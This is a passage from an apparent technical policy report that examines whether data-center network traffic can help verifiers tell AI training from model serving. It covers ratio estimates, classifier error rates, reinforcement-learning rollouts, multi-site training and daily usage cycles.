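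The ratio can even be higher for a training run than for a data center serving users. For example, 32,000 GPUs serving users with individually packaged tokens would send out 96 Gb/s. If their storage links run at 6 percent of capacity, the average that nacicankaya assumes, they carry 192 Tb/s, and the ratio is 500 in a million. If the same chips instead train a model, send out only 0.26 Gb/s of monitoring data, and save a 48 TB checkpoint to local storage every hour, the storage traffic averages about 107 Gb/s, and the ratio is around 2,400 in a million. That is almost five times the ratio of the service, although the training run exchanges less than a three-hundredth as much data with the outside.

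An operator can also raise the ratio by moving internal traffic to links that the verifier doesn't measure. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that diagnoses slow training jobs from network records. They note that when several chips in one machine share a calculation, their exchanges never reach the network switches. Fitting more of a training run into each machine or rack therefore lowers the measured internal traffic and makes the run look more like serving. nacicankaya expects this blind spot to grow as manufacturers build larger racks with copper links inside.

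The number of chips is a steadier denominator. Inspectors can count the chips, and the count doesn't change from minute to minute.

### From bytes to explained compute

Dividing external traffic by the number of chips gives the traffic per chip, which the verifier can compare with the estimates for a busy service. The calculation also works in reverse, from the traffic to the number of chips that could have produced it. That number is the explained compute:

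explained chips = outgoing bytes per second ÷ (bytes per token × tokens delivered per second per chip)

A data center with 100,000 GPUs might send out 4 GB per second. If each GPU delivers 2,000 tokens per second at 200 bytes per token, 10,000 GPUs could have produced all of that traffic, and it doesn't explain what the other 90,000 are doing. At 20 bytes per token, the same traffic would require all 100,000. The table adds three cases with lower throughput.

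| Bytes per token | Tokens delivered per second per GPU | GPUs explained by 4 GB/s | Share of 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 200 | 400 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 200% |

The row with 400 tokens represents a reasoning model whose GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens per second but send only one in five to users. A result of 200 percent is impossible if the traffic consists only of answers. Either the assumptions are wrong or something else is producing half of the bytes, which would give the verifier reason to look more closely.

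Estimates of throughput vary even within a single work. nacicankaya uses about 1,500 tokens per second per GPU to estimate the pod's traffic, but 1,000 when discussing what an operator might smuggle out of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A careful verifier would therefore calculate a range for the number of chips that the traffic could explain. The verifier would clear the operator only if the traffic accounts for the chips even at the low end of the range, and accuse the operator only if it fails to account for them even at the high end. In the example above, 4 GB per second is not enough to justify either conclusion.

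An agreement could narrow the range by fixing the format. With ten tokens in each package, or about 24 bytes per token, 4 GB per second corresponds to 167 million tokens per second. At DeepSeek's average of 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, producing that many would take about 156,000 GPUs, more than the 100,000 in the data center. At 2,800, the highest throughput among the tests described earlier, it would take about 60,000, so up to 40,000 GPUs might still be doing something else.

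How much this matters depends on the size of the forbidden run. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier needs about 5.4 million GPU-days on H100s. Assuming equal efficiency, the 40,000 unexplained GPUs could finish it in 135 days, and 10,000 would need about a year and a half. Scher and Thiergart describe the general form of this argument, in which an operator shows that the chips have too few unverified hours left for a violation. They consider the argument difficult to make with most classification methods. Traffic counts could contribute to it, although unexplained chips may be idle.

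### Who can measure what

Someone without access to the building can look for leases of optical fiber and for records of peering, the direct exchange of traffic between two networks. These usually show capacity at best, not actual traffic. Six links of 100 Gb/s would be enough for the 200,000-GPU service in nacicankaya's estimate, but an operator might lease the same links for backups or as spares. Peering records may also describe a company's whole network, in which case the capacity can't be traced to one data center. For example, nacicankaya mentions content delivery networks (operators of servers close to users) that peer with more than 13,000 other networks at a total capacity above 405 Tb/s.

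A network carrier can count the bytes on the links it runs, but not on other carriers' links or on dark fiber, which an operator leases without equipment and connects to its own equipment. The carrier also can't measure traffic inside the data center, so it can't calculate the external-to-internal ratio.

Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already record bandwidth use between servers to keep their services running. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often use such measurements to understand and optimize their customers' workloads. These records are useful only to a regulator who trusts the provider.

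An inspector at the facility edge can measure external traffic with independent equipment, but measuring internal traffic requires much deeper access. nacicankaya estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent as much as the monitored data center, and taps on optical links between chips 0.2 to 1.5 percent, compared with less than 0.01 percent for taps at the edge. These taps would fingerprint the data or a sample of it. A simple byte counter needs less processing power, but someone still has to install it on many more links than at the edge. The copper links inside racks are the hardest to reach because a passive splitter can't divert part of their signal, as it can on optical fiber.

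Encryption has a limited effect on these measurements. It hides the text, the name of the model and the formatting around each token, but leaves the number of bytes, their direction, their timing and the outermost network addresses visible. If the operator combines many connections into one encrypted tunnel, those addresses may identify only the two ends of the tunnel.

Sources disagree about how much of the traffic at the edge is encrypted. nacicankaya says it is often plain text, while Cankaya and colleagues say that packets are encrypted when they pass through the router at the building's boundary and are decrypted by a gateway farther inside. Both accounts can be true of different companies, or of one company that decrypts users' messages at an outpost and encrypts them again for the trip to the data center. A byte counter works either way, but a verifier who wants to calculate explained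 compute has to know how many bytes surround each token, which encryption hides. Cankaya and colleagues therefore place their device after the gateway, where it can read the packets.

### Likelihood ratios, false alarms and base rates

Whatever the verifier measures, a reading is evidence only to the extent that it is more common in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

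likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if the chips are training ÷ probability of the reading if they are serving

To get the odds that a site is training, the verifier multiplies the odds before the measurement by the likelihood ratio. For a test that raises an alarm when traffic is low, the verifier needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest services that trigger the alarm, and the miss rate, which is the share of hidden training sites that don't. The base rate, the share of sites that are cheating, is just as important.

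Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 data centers declare that they are serving users, but 20 of them are secretly training instead. A test based on the traffic ratio flags 90 percent of the training sites and 5 percent of the honest ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 18. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 training sites and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 27 percent of the flagged sites are training. Of the 933 sites it doesn't flag, two are training, which is 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent of all sites before the test. Such a test would be a reasonable way to choose sites for inspection but a poor basis for an accusation.

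Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Repeating the test doesn't solve this by itself. If an honest operator's service triggers the alarm because it sends answers in a compact format, it will keep triggering it, so ten alarms at the same site may provide little more evidence than one. Measuring more often also produces more false alarms by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute reading, an honest operator's data center would set off about three alarms a day.

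The likelihood ratio also depends on how many dishonest operators fake their traffic. If half of them send out enough fake traffic to look like busy services, heavy traffic is at most twice as likely at an honest site as at a dishonest one, however precisely the verifier measures it. If all of them do, heavy traffic is no evidence of honesty.

### Classifiers that researchers have tested

Researchers have measured these error rates for several other signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports on 930 five-second recordings from a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. The GPU ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models not used to train it, whereas always guessing the most common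 category would have been right 55 percent of the time. But the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the token-by-token generation that occupies most of the GPUs in the serving pod discussed above.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training from readings that GPUs report once per second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. If a test of whole data centers had the same ratio, 40 percent of the alarms in the hypothetical example would be correct.

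Both results fell when the operator tried to hide training. The hardest case for Gargiulo and Kulp was a method that updates only a small set of added weights and hides each update among decoy inference. A classifier trained on other disguises but not this one detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 percent. Rahman and Tajdari detected 43 to 87 percent of the training when the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise that the latest version had not been trained on.

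Hiding training from a power probe also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown from their disguises for four models, and it ranged from 28 to 69 percent. The power signal comes from the chip's own work, so the operator can change it only by changing that work. By contrast, an operator can add external traffic without slowing any GPUs.

Measurements of a whole building are a closer comparison. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose metering a facility's power supply. During training, power draw rises and falls roughly once per second as the chips alternate between calculating and pooling gradients. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute reading. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of readings, but over a full day the method still detected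 at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. These results come from simulated power data, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector.

The closest test of identifying workloads from network traffic is a system by Jiang and colleagues, which has run on a large commercial training platform since October 2024. The system groups GPUs that exchange data with each other, then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines. From one minute of records, it identified every training job correctly. However, the platform was built for training, so the system had to distinguish training jobs from each other, not from serving. It also relied on internal traffic data, including which GPUs communicated with each other, which a verifier at the facility edge does not have.

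No comparable test of external traffic appears to have been published. One would require recordings from data centers known to be serving, training or doing both, in different formats and at different times of day. Even a thousand hours of data from one company would mostly show how that company packages its answers, so the test would also have to try the classifier on operators that were not in its training data, as Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on new models.

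A verifier could do without examples of training by recording the declared work at the site and looking for later departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on the power draw of one H200 running a small model. The experiment alternated inference with training, and the monitor detected all 188 training periods, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the same rate on each of 100,000 GPUs would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

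The method fails if the operator corrupts the recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training, without raising more alarms on permitted work. With external traffic, an operator could corrupt the recordings without training during the inspection. It could serve users on all 100,000 GPUs at 20 bytes per token while the inspectors record a normal level of 4 GB per second. After they leave, it could switch to 200 bytes per token, produce the same 4 GB per second with 10,000 GPUs, and train on the other 90,000.

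## Workloads that break the link between user traffic and serving

The argument's first two premises, that serving needs exchange with the outside and that training needs only data loaded in advance, are true. But they don't let a verifier infer training from low external traffic, or serving from high traffic. Inferring training from low traffic assumes that chips running a finished model usually run it for outside users. High traffic indicates serving only if operators keep each training run, and everything it needs, inside one building. Both assumptions are false for many honest operators.

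### Inference for the developer's own use

AI companies use their own models heavily, including as research agents that write code, start experiments and read the results. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second for eight hours produces 1.44 million tokens, or 5.8 MB of plain text. If the researcher receives only a one-page summary at the end, about 4 kB leaves the data center. If the agent instead streams each token to the researcher's screen in a 250-byte packet, the same job sends out 360 MB, and the researcher's connection looks just like a customer's.

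Synthetic data is text, code or other material that one model produces for training another. At DeepSeek's average of 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU, 32,000 GPUs could generate 40 trillion tokens in about two weeks, which is as many as Lucid's reference run uses. If the next model will train in the same building, none of this data has to leave. If the GPUs streamed the same tokens to users one at a time, they would send out 68 Gb/s throughout those two weeks. Sending the dataset to another site as it grows would average only 1.1 Gb/s.

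Developers also evaluate their models by running them on test questions or tasks and scoring the results. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding software company Cursor runs a fixed copy of its production software for each evaluation, reserves a group of GPUs and copies the checkpoint to them from the region where training takes place. The checkpoint of a model with about a trillion parameters, like Cursor's, is on the order of 1 TB. An evaluation site may therefore receive one large transfer and then exchange very little data, even though its chips are running the same software that customers use.

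### How much computing goes to internal work

Research and development (R&D) appears to take up about half of AI companies' computing, based on the available figures, though companies rarely publish the split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products. If the same split held in December, the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s was used for R&D rather than for customers' requests.

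For Anthropic, Epoch AI, a research institute, relies on press reports of the company's projections for 2025. These imply $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference, so R&D makes up 60 percent of the two combined. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported by TechSpot, also show more spending on R&D than on inference. The company paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D, while its cost of revenue, which is likely mostly inference, was $7.5 billion. The two OpenAI figures are only a rough guide to chip use, since either may include other expenses.

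Most R&D computing goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released, rather than to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose figures extend into 2025. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments.

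None of these figures separates inference from training within R&D, so the share of chips that run models for internal use is unknown. Still, if OpenAI's R&D chips all had equally little user traffic in 2024, a verifier who took low traffic as a sign of a final training run would have been wrong about 90% of the time, weighted by spending. Many of the experiments were small training runs, which an agreement on large runs might permit.

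### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers in order to be trained on them. Developers use it mostly after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large dataset. A typical step works as follows:

1. The model receives a batch of tasks, such as math problems or bugs in a program, and makes several attempts at each.
2. A checker scores every attempt, for example by running the repaired program's tests.
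3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The machines that generate the attempts load the new weights, and the next step begins.

The attempts are called rollouts, and generating them is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent of the time of a training step. In the paper's own tests, rollouts took 49 percent with ordinary answers and 58 percent with longer chains of reasoning. These are shares of the time spent on reinforcement learning, not of a company's total computing.

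Rollouts run on the same inference software as a public service, so a verifier who looked only at that software might well conclude that the chips were serving. One difference from serving is that the next training step often has to wait for the slowest rollouts, which leaves some machines idle. If the whole process takes place in one building, almost no traffic enters or leaves it, as in a pretraining run.

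However, some developers now generate rollouts far from the site where they update the weights. Cursor's training job used GPUs in three regions, and the clusters generating its rollouts were in the US and Europe. Cursor hired Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, to operate those clusters. Fireworks was therefore serving an outside customer that used the answers to train a model. A verifier at the edge of a Fireworks data center would see real requests arrive from another organization and real answers leave.

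A rollout can even involve more outgoing traffic than an ordinary answer. Cursor's model is a mixture of experts, and small numerical differences can make the training software send a token to different experts than the inference software did. To prevent this, the inference software returns a list of the experts it used for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer. With 60 of these layers and eight experts per token in each, the list has 480 entries per token. At two bytes per entry, it takes up 960 bytes, nearly four times the size of a 250-byte streamed package. At DeepSeek's throughput, 32,000 GPUs would send about 260 Gb/s to the training site before compression, compared with 68 Gb/s if they streamed the same number of tokens to users.

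The new weights travel in the opposite direction, and until recently sending them seemed to be the main obstacle to separating the two jobs. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that sending a full trillion-parameter checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions would take 87.5 minutes. But the receiver already has most of that data. Each weight is a 16-bit number with only about two or three significant decimal digits, and the adjustments in reinforcement learning are so small that rounding usually cancels them. In six models, only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the stored values changed at each step.

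Sending only the changes to the weights reduces the traffic. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that this reduced traffic by a factor of about 79. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average update of 20.3 gibibytes (GiB) for a 1,024 GiB checkpoint. Cursor describes its updates as a handful of gigabytes. Fireworks sells this service and has an interest in making it look practical, but independent measurements of how few weights change support its claim.

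The time between updates varies, but if one goes out every ten minutes, full copies of the 1,024 GiB checkpoint would average 15 Gb/s. Fireworks sends a full copy only occasionally and cuts total traffic by 94 percent, to about 0.9 Gb/s, so the updates are easy to miss at the edge. If a verifier notices the job at all, it will probably be from the rollouts, which look like the answers of a busy service.

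### Gradients between sites

Pretraining can also run across several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch. The sites then combine their gradients so that all copies get the same update. The amount of data each site exchanges depends on the size of the model rather than the number of chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate the traffic from training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, across several sites. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients total 1.34 TB. If the sites exchange them every 10 seconds, a plausible time for one training step, each site needs an average of about 1.1 Tb/s in each direction. That is almost twice the 600 Gb/s that nacicankaya estimated for 200,000 GPUs serving users. A verifier who assumes that heavy traffic means serving would therefore mistake this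 training run for a very large service.

The sites can exchange far less data if they synchronize less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. If each step takes 10 seconds and the sites synchronize every 500 steps, they exchange data once every 5,000 seconds, and average traffic between them falls to about 2 Gb/s. The table compares the traffic at different intervals with the outgoing traffic of a service that streams each token in its own packet.

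| Time between exchanges | Average traffic in each direction | GPUs that would send as much while serving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,070 Gb/s | 357,000 |
| 100 seconds | 107 Gb/s | 36,000 |
| 1,000 seconds | 11 Gb/s | 3,600 |
| 5,000 seconds | 2.1 Gb/s | 710 |

The explained-compute calculation would flag the top row at most data centers, because a site with 100,000 GPUs can't produce as many answers as 357,000 GPUs would. It would not flag an exchange every 100 seconds at a site with 36,000 GPUs, because a fully busy service could produce that much traffic. With an exchange every 5,000 seconds, traffic in both directions combined averages 4.3 Gb/s, close to the 5.1 Gb/s estimated for 32,000 GPUs serving users in a compact format.

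Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo by training a model with 8 billion parameters on their two servers. Synchronizing every 500 steps cut the data exchanged from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, but these stood out only because the inference traffic used for comparison averaged about 10 kB per second. That is half of what a single busy GPU exchanges in the compact estimate. A verifier would find such spikes much harder to detect in a building where thousands of GPUs also serve users.

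There is little sign so far that infrequent exchange makes the resulting model worse. Google DeepMind (2026) used a version of the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, and reports that models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones. It describes these speeds as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. At the same speeds, one exchange of the 671-billion-parameter model's gradients would take between 36 and 90 minutes. A test at 12 billion parameters can't show whether the method works equally well for models of that size.

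### Multi-site training by large developers

Large developers already train across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

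Microsoft is building for this on a much larger scale. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network between its AI data centers, built because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of single facilities. The company laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the US in one year. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft designed two of the connected campuses, about 700 miles apart in Wisconsin and Atlanta, to operate as one machine for serving as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta campus has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s and thinks OpenAI probably uses it for training.

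If all those chips streamed answers to users at the rate in nacicankaya's estimate, the campus would send out about 2.3 Tb/s. Exchanging gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model every 10 seconds would use less than half of that, so at a site this large, even a training run that synchronizes at every step could be mistaken for a service running at about half capacity. A 6-trillion-parameter model, the size Lucid assumes for the current frontier, would need 9.6 Tb/s for the same exchange.

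A fiber's capacity depends on the equipment at each end, so its length doesn't show how much data it carries. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gb/s each, or 51 Tb/s in total. A single pair would then be more than enough for the gradients of the 6-trillion-parameter model.

Epoch AI also considered a much larger run, in which 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, combining gradients about every five seconds. To finish each exchange in under a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need links of 6 petabits (6,000 Tb) per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Each link would carry about 230 Tb/s averaged over the whole training step, while all 3.7 million GPUs together would send out only about 11 Tb/s if they served users. The network would cost about $410 million,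 less than 1 percent of the estimated $90 billion for building the data centers, so cost is unlikely to stop a developer from building it.

A verifier can avoid some of this confusion by treating connected sites as one facility. If the operator declares both campuses and the fiber between them, the verifier can count the gradients they exchange as internal traffic. Inspectors then have to cover every site in the group and confirm that the dedicated fiber has no other exits. This works best for runs that synchronize at every step, because they need dedicated links. A run that synchronizes every hour or two can use ordinary connections, where its data mixes with the site's other traffic.

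### Remote datasets and outside tools

Training data can also come from outside during a run. An operator might keep a dataset at another site because several teams use it or because local storage is full. Text adds little traffic, since even 40 trillion tokens average only 0.16 Gb/s over 90 days. But ten million hours of video at 10 megabits per second, a fairly high quality, would average 46 Gb/s over the same period, almost half of what 32,000 GPUs would send in nacicankaya's serving estimate. Almost all of the video traffic would be incoming, so a verifier who measures each direction separately has a better chance of recognizing it.

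Training an agent can generate traffic throughout the run because the agent practices using tools. During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model worked in simulated computers, each with a complete development environment and a browser. Cursor's platform manages hundreds of thousands of these computers per cluster and can start more than 500 per second in each cluster. Cursor ran the training job across four CPU regions and three GPU regions. When the environments and the GPUs are in different buildings, every command from the model and every result returned to it crosses the data center's boundary.

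Some of the practice also sent requests to the public Internet. Cursor routes these requests through a proxy, a service that passes them on, limits what the agent may access and removes sensitive information. Some tools, such as code search, ran outside the simulated computers, on a copy of the servers behind Cursor's product.

The volume depends on the tasks. If 100,000 agents each took one turn per minute and exchanged a total of about 530 kB per turn, like the personal assistant agent described earlier, together they would exchange 7 Gb/s. That is more traffic than 32,000 GPUs would exchange when serving users in a compact format. Much of it would be ordinary web traffic to and from many different addresses, which would stop if the developer replaced the live web with a stored copy.

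### Readings from a simple traffic rule

The simplest rule for a verifier is to classify a data center with heavy external traffic as serving and one with light traffic as training. The table shows the results of applying this rule to honest operators, assuming 32,000 GPUs unless stated otherwise. The traffic volumes come from the estimates above and exclude checkpoint copies sent off-site.

| Workload | External volume | Reading under the rule | What the chips are doing |
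|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service, one token per package | 96 Gb/s | Serving | Serving |
| Pretraining at one site | About 0.4 Gb/s | Training | Training |
| Synthetic data kept on site | About 0.3 Gb/s, all monitoring | Training | Inference without outside users |
| One research agent working for eight hours | 4 kB to 360 MB in total | Depends on the format | Inference without outside users |
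| Reinforcement learning at one site | Under 1 Gb/s | Training | Training, with much of the time spent on inference |
| Rollouts for a trainer elsewhere | Up to about 260 Gb/s | Serving | Inference for training |
| Multi-site pretraining, exchange every 10 seconds, any number of GPUs | 1,070 Gb/s each way | Serving | Training |
| Multi-site pretraining, exchange every 5,000 seconds, any number of GPUs | 2.1 Gb/s each way | Compact serving | Training |
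| Training on video from another site | 46 Gb/s | Serving | Training |
| Training 100,000 agents with outside tools | About 7 Gb/s | Compact serving | Training, with much of the time spent on inference |

The rule works for the two workloads its supporters usually have in mind, a public service and a pretraining run in one building. It misclassifies the others, labeling some serving as training and some training as serving. An honest operator could explain most of these cases by declaring the workload in advance, but a dishonest operator could declare the same thing, so the verifier would need another way to check the declaration.

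### Whether an agreement should distinguish training from inference

The distinction between training and inference is most useful for the largest pretraining runs. Scher and Thiergart focus on these runs partly because their size is already a common measure of risk in policy. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Copies of the model also exchange gradients during pretraining, but not during serving.

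These runs are also hard to hide by spreading them across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* cites research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for frontier models, even across multiple locations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the public Internet is growing about 20-fold per year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but concludes that the groups doing it are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. These limits may not apply to a state that controls many data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators toward highly distributed training, so inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small sites.

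Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to apply, because it is unclear how an agreement should count rollouts. By a common approximation, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer trains once on every token it generates, rollouts account for 25 percent of the operations. If it discards half of the tokens, rollouts account for 40 percent. They may still occupy the chips 70 percent of the time or more, since generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. An agreement that counts only weight updates would leave out 25 to 40 percent of the operations in these examples, and a verifier who samples the chips at random would usually find them doing inference.

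Synthetic data raises the same problem over a longer period. A company could spend months generating and filtering text with an existing model, then train a new model on that text in a comparatively short run. A limit on the size of the training run would not cover most of the work that made the new model capable. Ansari lists distillation (training one model on another's output), fine-tuning, and splitting a run across reporting boundaries among the ways to get around a compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement may have to cover inference or post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

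For an agreement that limits only pretraining, the distinction still seems good enough, provided that inspectors cover all connected sites. If the agreement also restricts what developers do with finished models, inspectors would need to determine whether the output goes to users or into training another model. The chips perform the same calculation in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from hardware measurements alone. External traffic is more relevant because it can show that text left the building, but it can't show what the recipient did with the text. A company that serves real users may also keep their conversations and train on them later.

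## Timing, direction and number of clients as marks of real users

A chatbot service and a training run spread over two sites can exchange the same number of bytes in a day, but in different patterns. A verifier who can't tell them apart by their daily totals may therefore be able to do so by recording the time, direction, and source and destination addresses of each packet that crosses the facility edge.

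### The traffic of a service and of a bulk transfer

A service usually starts to reply within seconds because people are waiting, then streams its tokens in small pieces. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded the coding agents of 43 developers and found a median speed of 47 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Code and 34 for OpenAI's Codex, including the initial wait. A single connection thus carries one request in, then dozens of small packets per second out, then nothing until the next request.

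Other patterns come from the users as a group. They work by day and sleep at night, which produces daily and weekly cycles. They don't know each other, so the service has many separate connections that start and stop independently. Traffic sometimes jumps because many users act at once or one customer's program sends a thousand requests together.

A checkpoint copy has none of these marks of real users. One machine or group of machines sends large packets to another at a time the operator chose, and the traffic stops when the transfer is done. Gradients flow between the same few sites in both directions at once, in roughly equal amounts, at intervals that depend on the length of a training step.

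However, a data center serving AI models may not reply quickly or send a stream of small packets. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before an answer can be four times as long as the answer on average. If a provider withheld that reasoning, a user waiting for a 500-token answer would receive nothing while the model wrote 2,000 hidden tokens, which would take 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Many programs also request the whole answer in one piece. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of requests that were streamed fell over the year it studied.

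### Daily and weekly cycles

Several companies have released traces, which record the time and length of each request but not its text. The best known come from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The first Azure trace sampled two services on a single day, 11 November 2023, so it can't show a weekly cycle. A later trace of coding requests covers 10 to 16 May 2024, according to *IA-MoE* (2026). *AI Greenferencing* (2025) examined week-long Azure traces of coding and conversation and found clear daily and weekly patterns in both. The number of requests in one 15-minute period was almost perfectly correlated with the number in the next (above 0.994).

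In *BurstGPT*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied 213 days of traffic to a regional provider of OpenAI's models on Azure, which had more than 3,000 users. The number of conversations rose during working hours and fell at night and on weekends. Requests through the API, the interface that other programs use, came in irregular clusters that Wang and colleagues suspect were automated. Conversations made up less than 5 percent of all requests, so a verifier who counted all requests together might have missed the daily and weekly cycle.

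| Trace | Period | Requests | Cycle in the number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, conversations | 213 days | 0.46 million | Daily and weekly |
| Wang and colleagues, API | 213 days | 9.64 million | Irregular |
| Xiang and colleagues, 12 models on Alibaba's cloud | Four months | 3.54 billion | Afternoon peaks, early-morning lows |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, a global marketplace for models | Four months | 1.48 billion | None pronounced |
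| Nixon and colleagues, a platform with 314,970 users | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion | Daily and weekly |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing cycle to their platform's worldwide reach. When it's night for some users, it's afternoon for others. A simple model shows how complete the cancellation can be. Suppose a service has users in three regions eight hours apart, with shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ of the traffic, and each region's traffic rises and falls as a sine wave of the same relative size. The share of the cycle that remains in the total is

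√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − w₁w₂ − w₁w₃ − w₂w₃)

With equal shares, the result is zero. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, it is 26 percent, so if traffic in each region swings 60 percent above and below its average, the total swings 16 percent above and below its own. A swing of that size would still be easy to see over a few weeks. The platform in the one-year trace also kept its cycle, with most traffic on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, so a large service doesn't necessarily have flat traffic.

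Even the global marketplace showed a trace of the daily cycle. The change in requests from one second to the next was smallest around midday and largest late at night, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to lighter, more irregular traffic at night. This explanation conflicts slightly with their finding that volume had no pronounced cycle, although a weak cycle might be enough to account for the difference.

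A strong daily cycle in traffic is good evidence of human users, but it also means that some chips are free for training at night. Suppose traffic at a data center with 100,000 GPUs accounts for all of them during the day but only 40,000 during eight hours of the night. That leaves 20,000 GPU-days unaccounted for in every 24 hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, estimated earlier to need 5.4 million GPU-days, could then be finished in about nine months, or about five months if the operator kept its H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed. DeepSeek already reassigns chips this way, moving servers to research and training at night.

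Comparing traffic with power draw could help show whether a site is serving models. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes power draw at inference sites as smooth, with a daily pattern driven by users, and at training sites as synchronized and volatile. This is a general description, not a measurement of particular sites. But if a building's traffic falls by half at night while its power draw stays level, the chips are probably doing something other than serving models.

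### Bursts and requests sent by programs

Researchers usually measure burstiness by the gaps between requests:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

One measure of burstiness is 0 when requests arrive at perfectly regular intervals, 1 when they arrive independently at a constant average rate, and higher when they cluster. Nixon and colleagues found values above 1 for most models, and *DualScale* (2026) reports that a seven-day Azure trace was bursty at every timescale from seconds to hours. On the global marketplace, the busiest 5 percent of seconds contained at least 9.5 percent of an hour's requests on average, and up to 18 percent for small models at certain hours.

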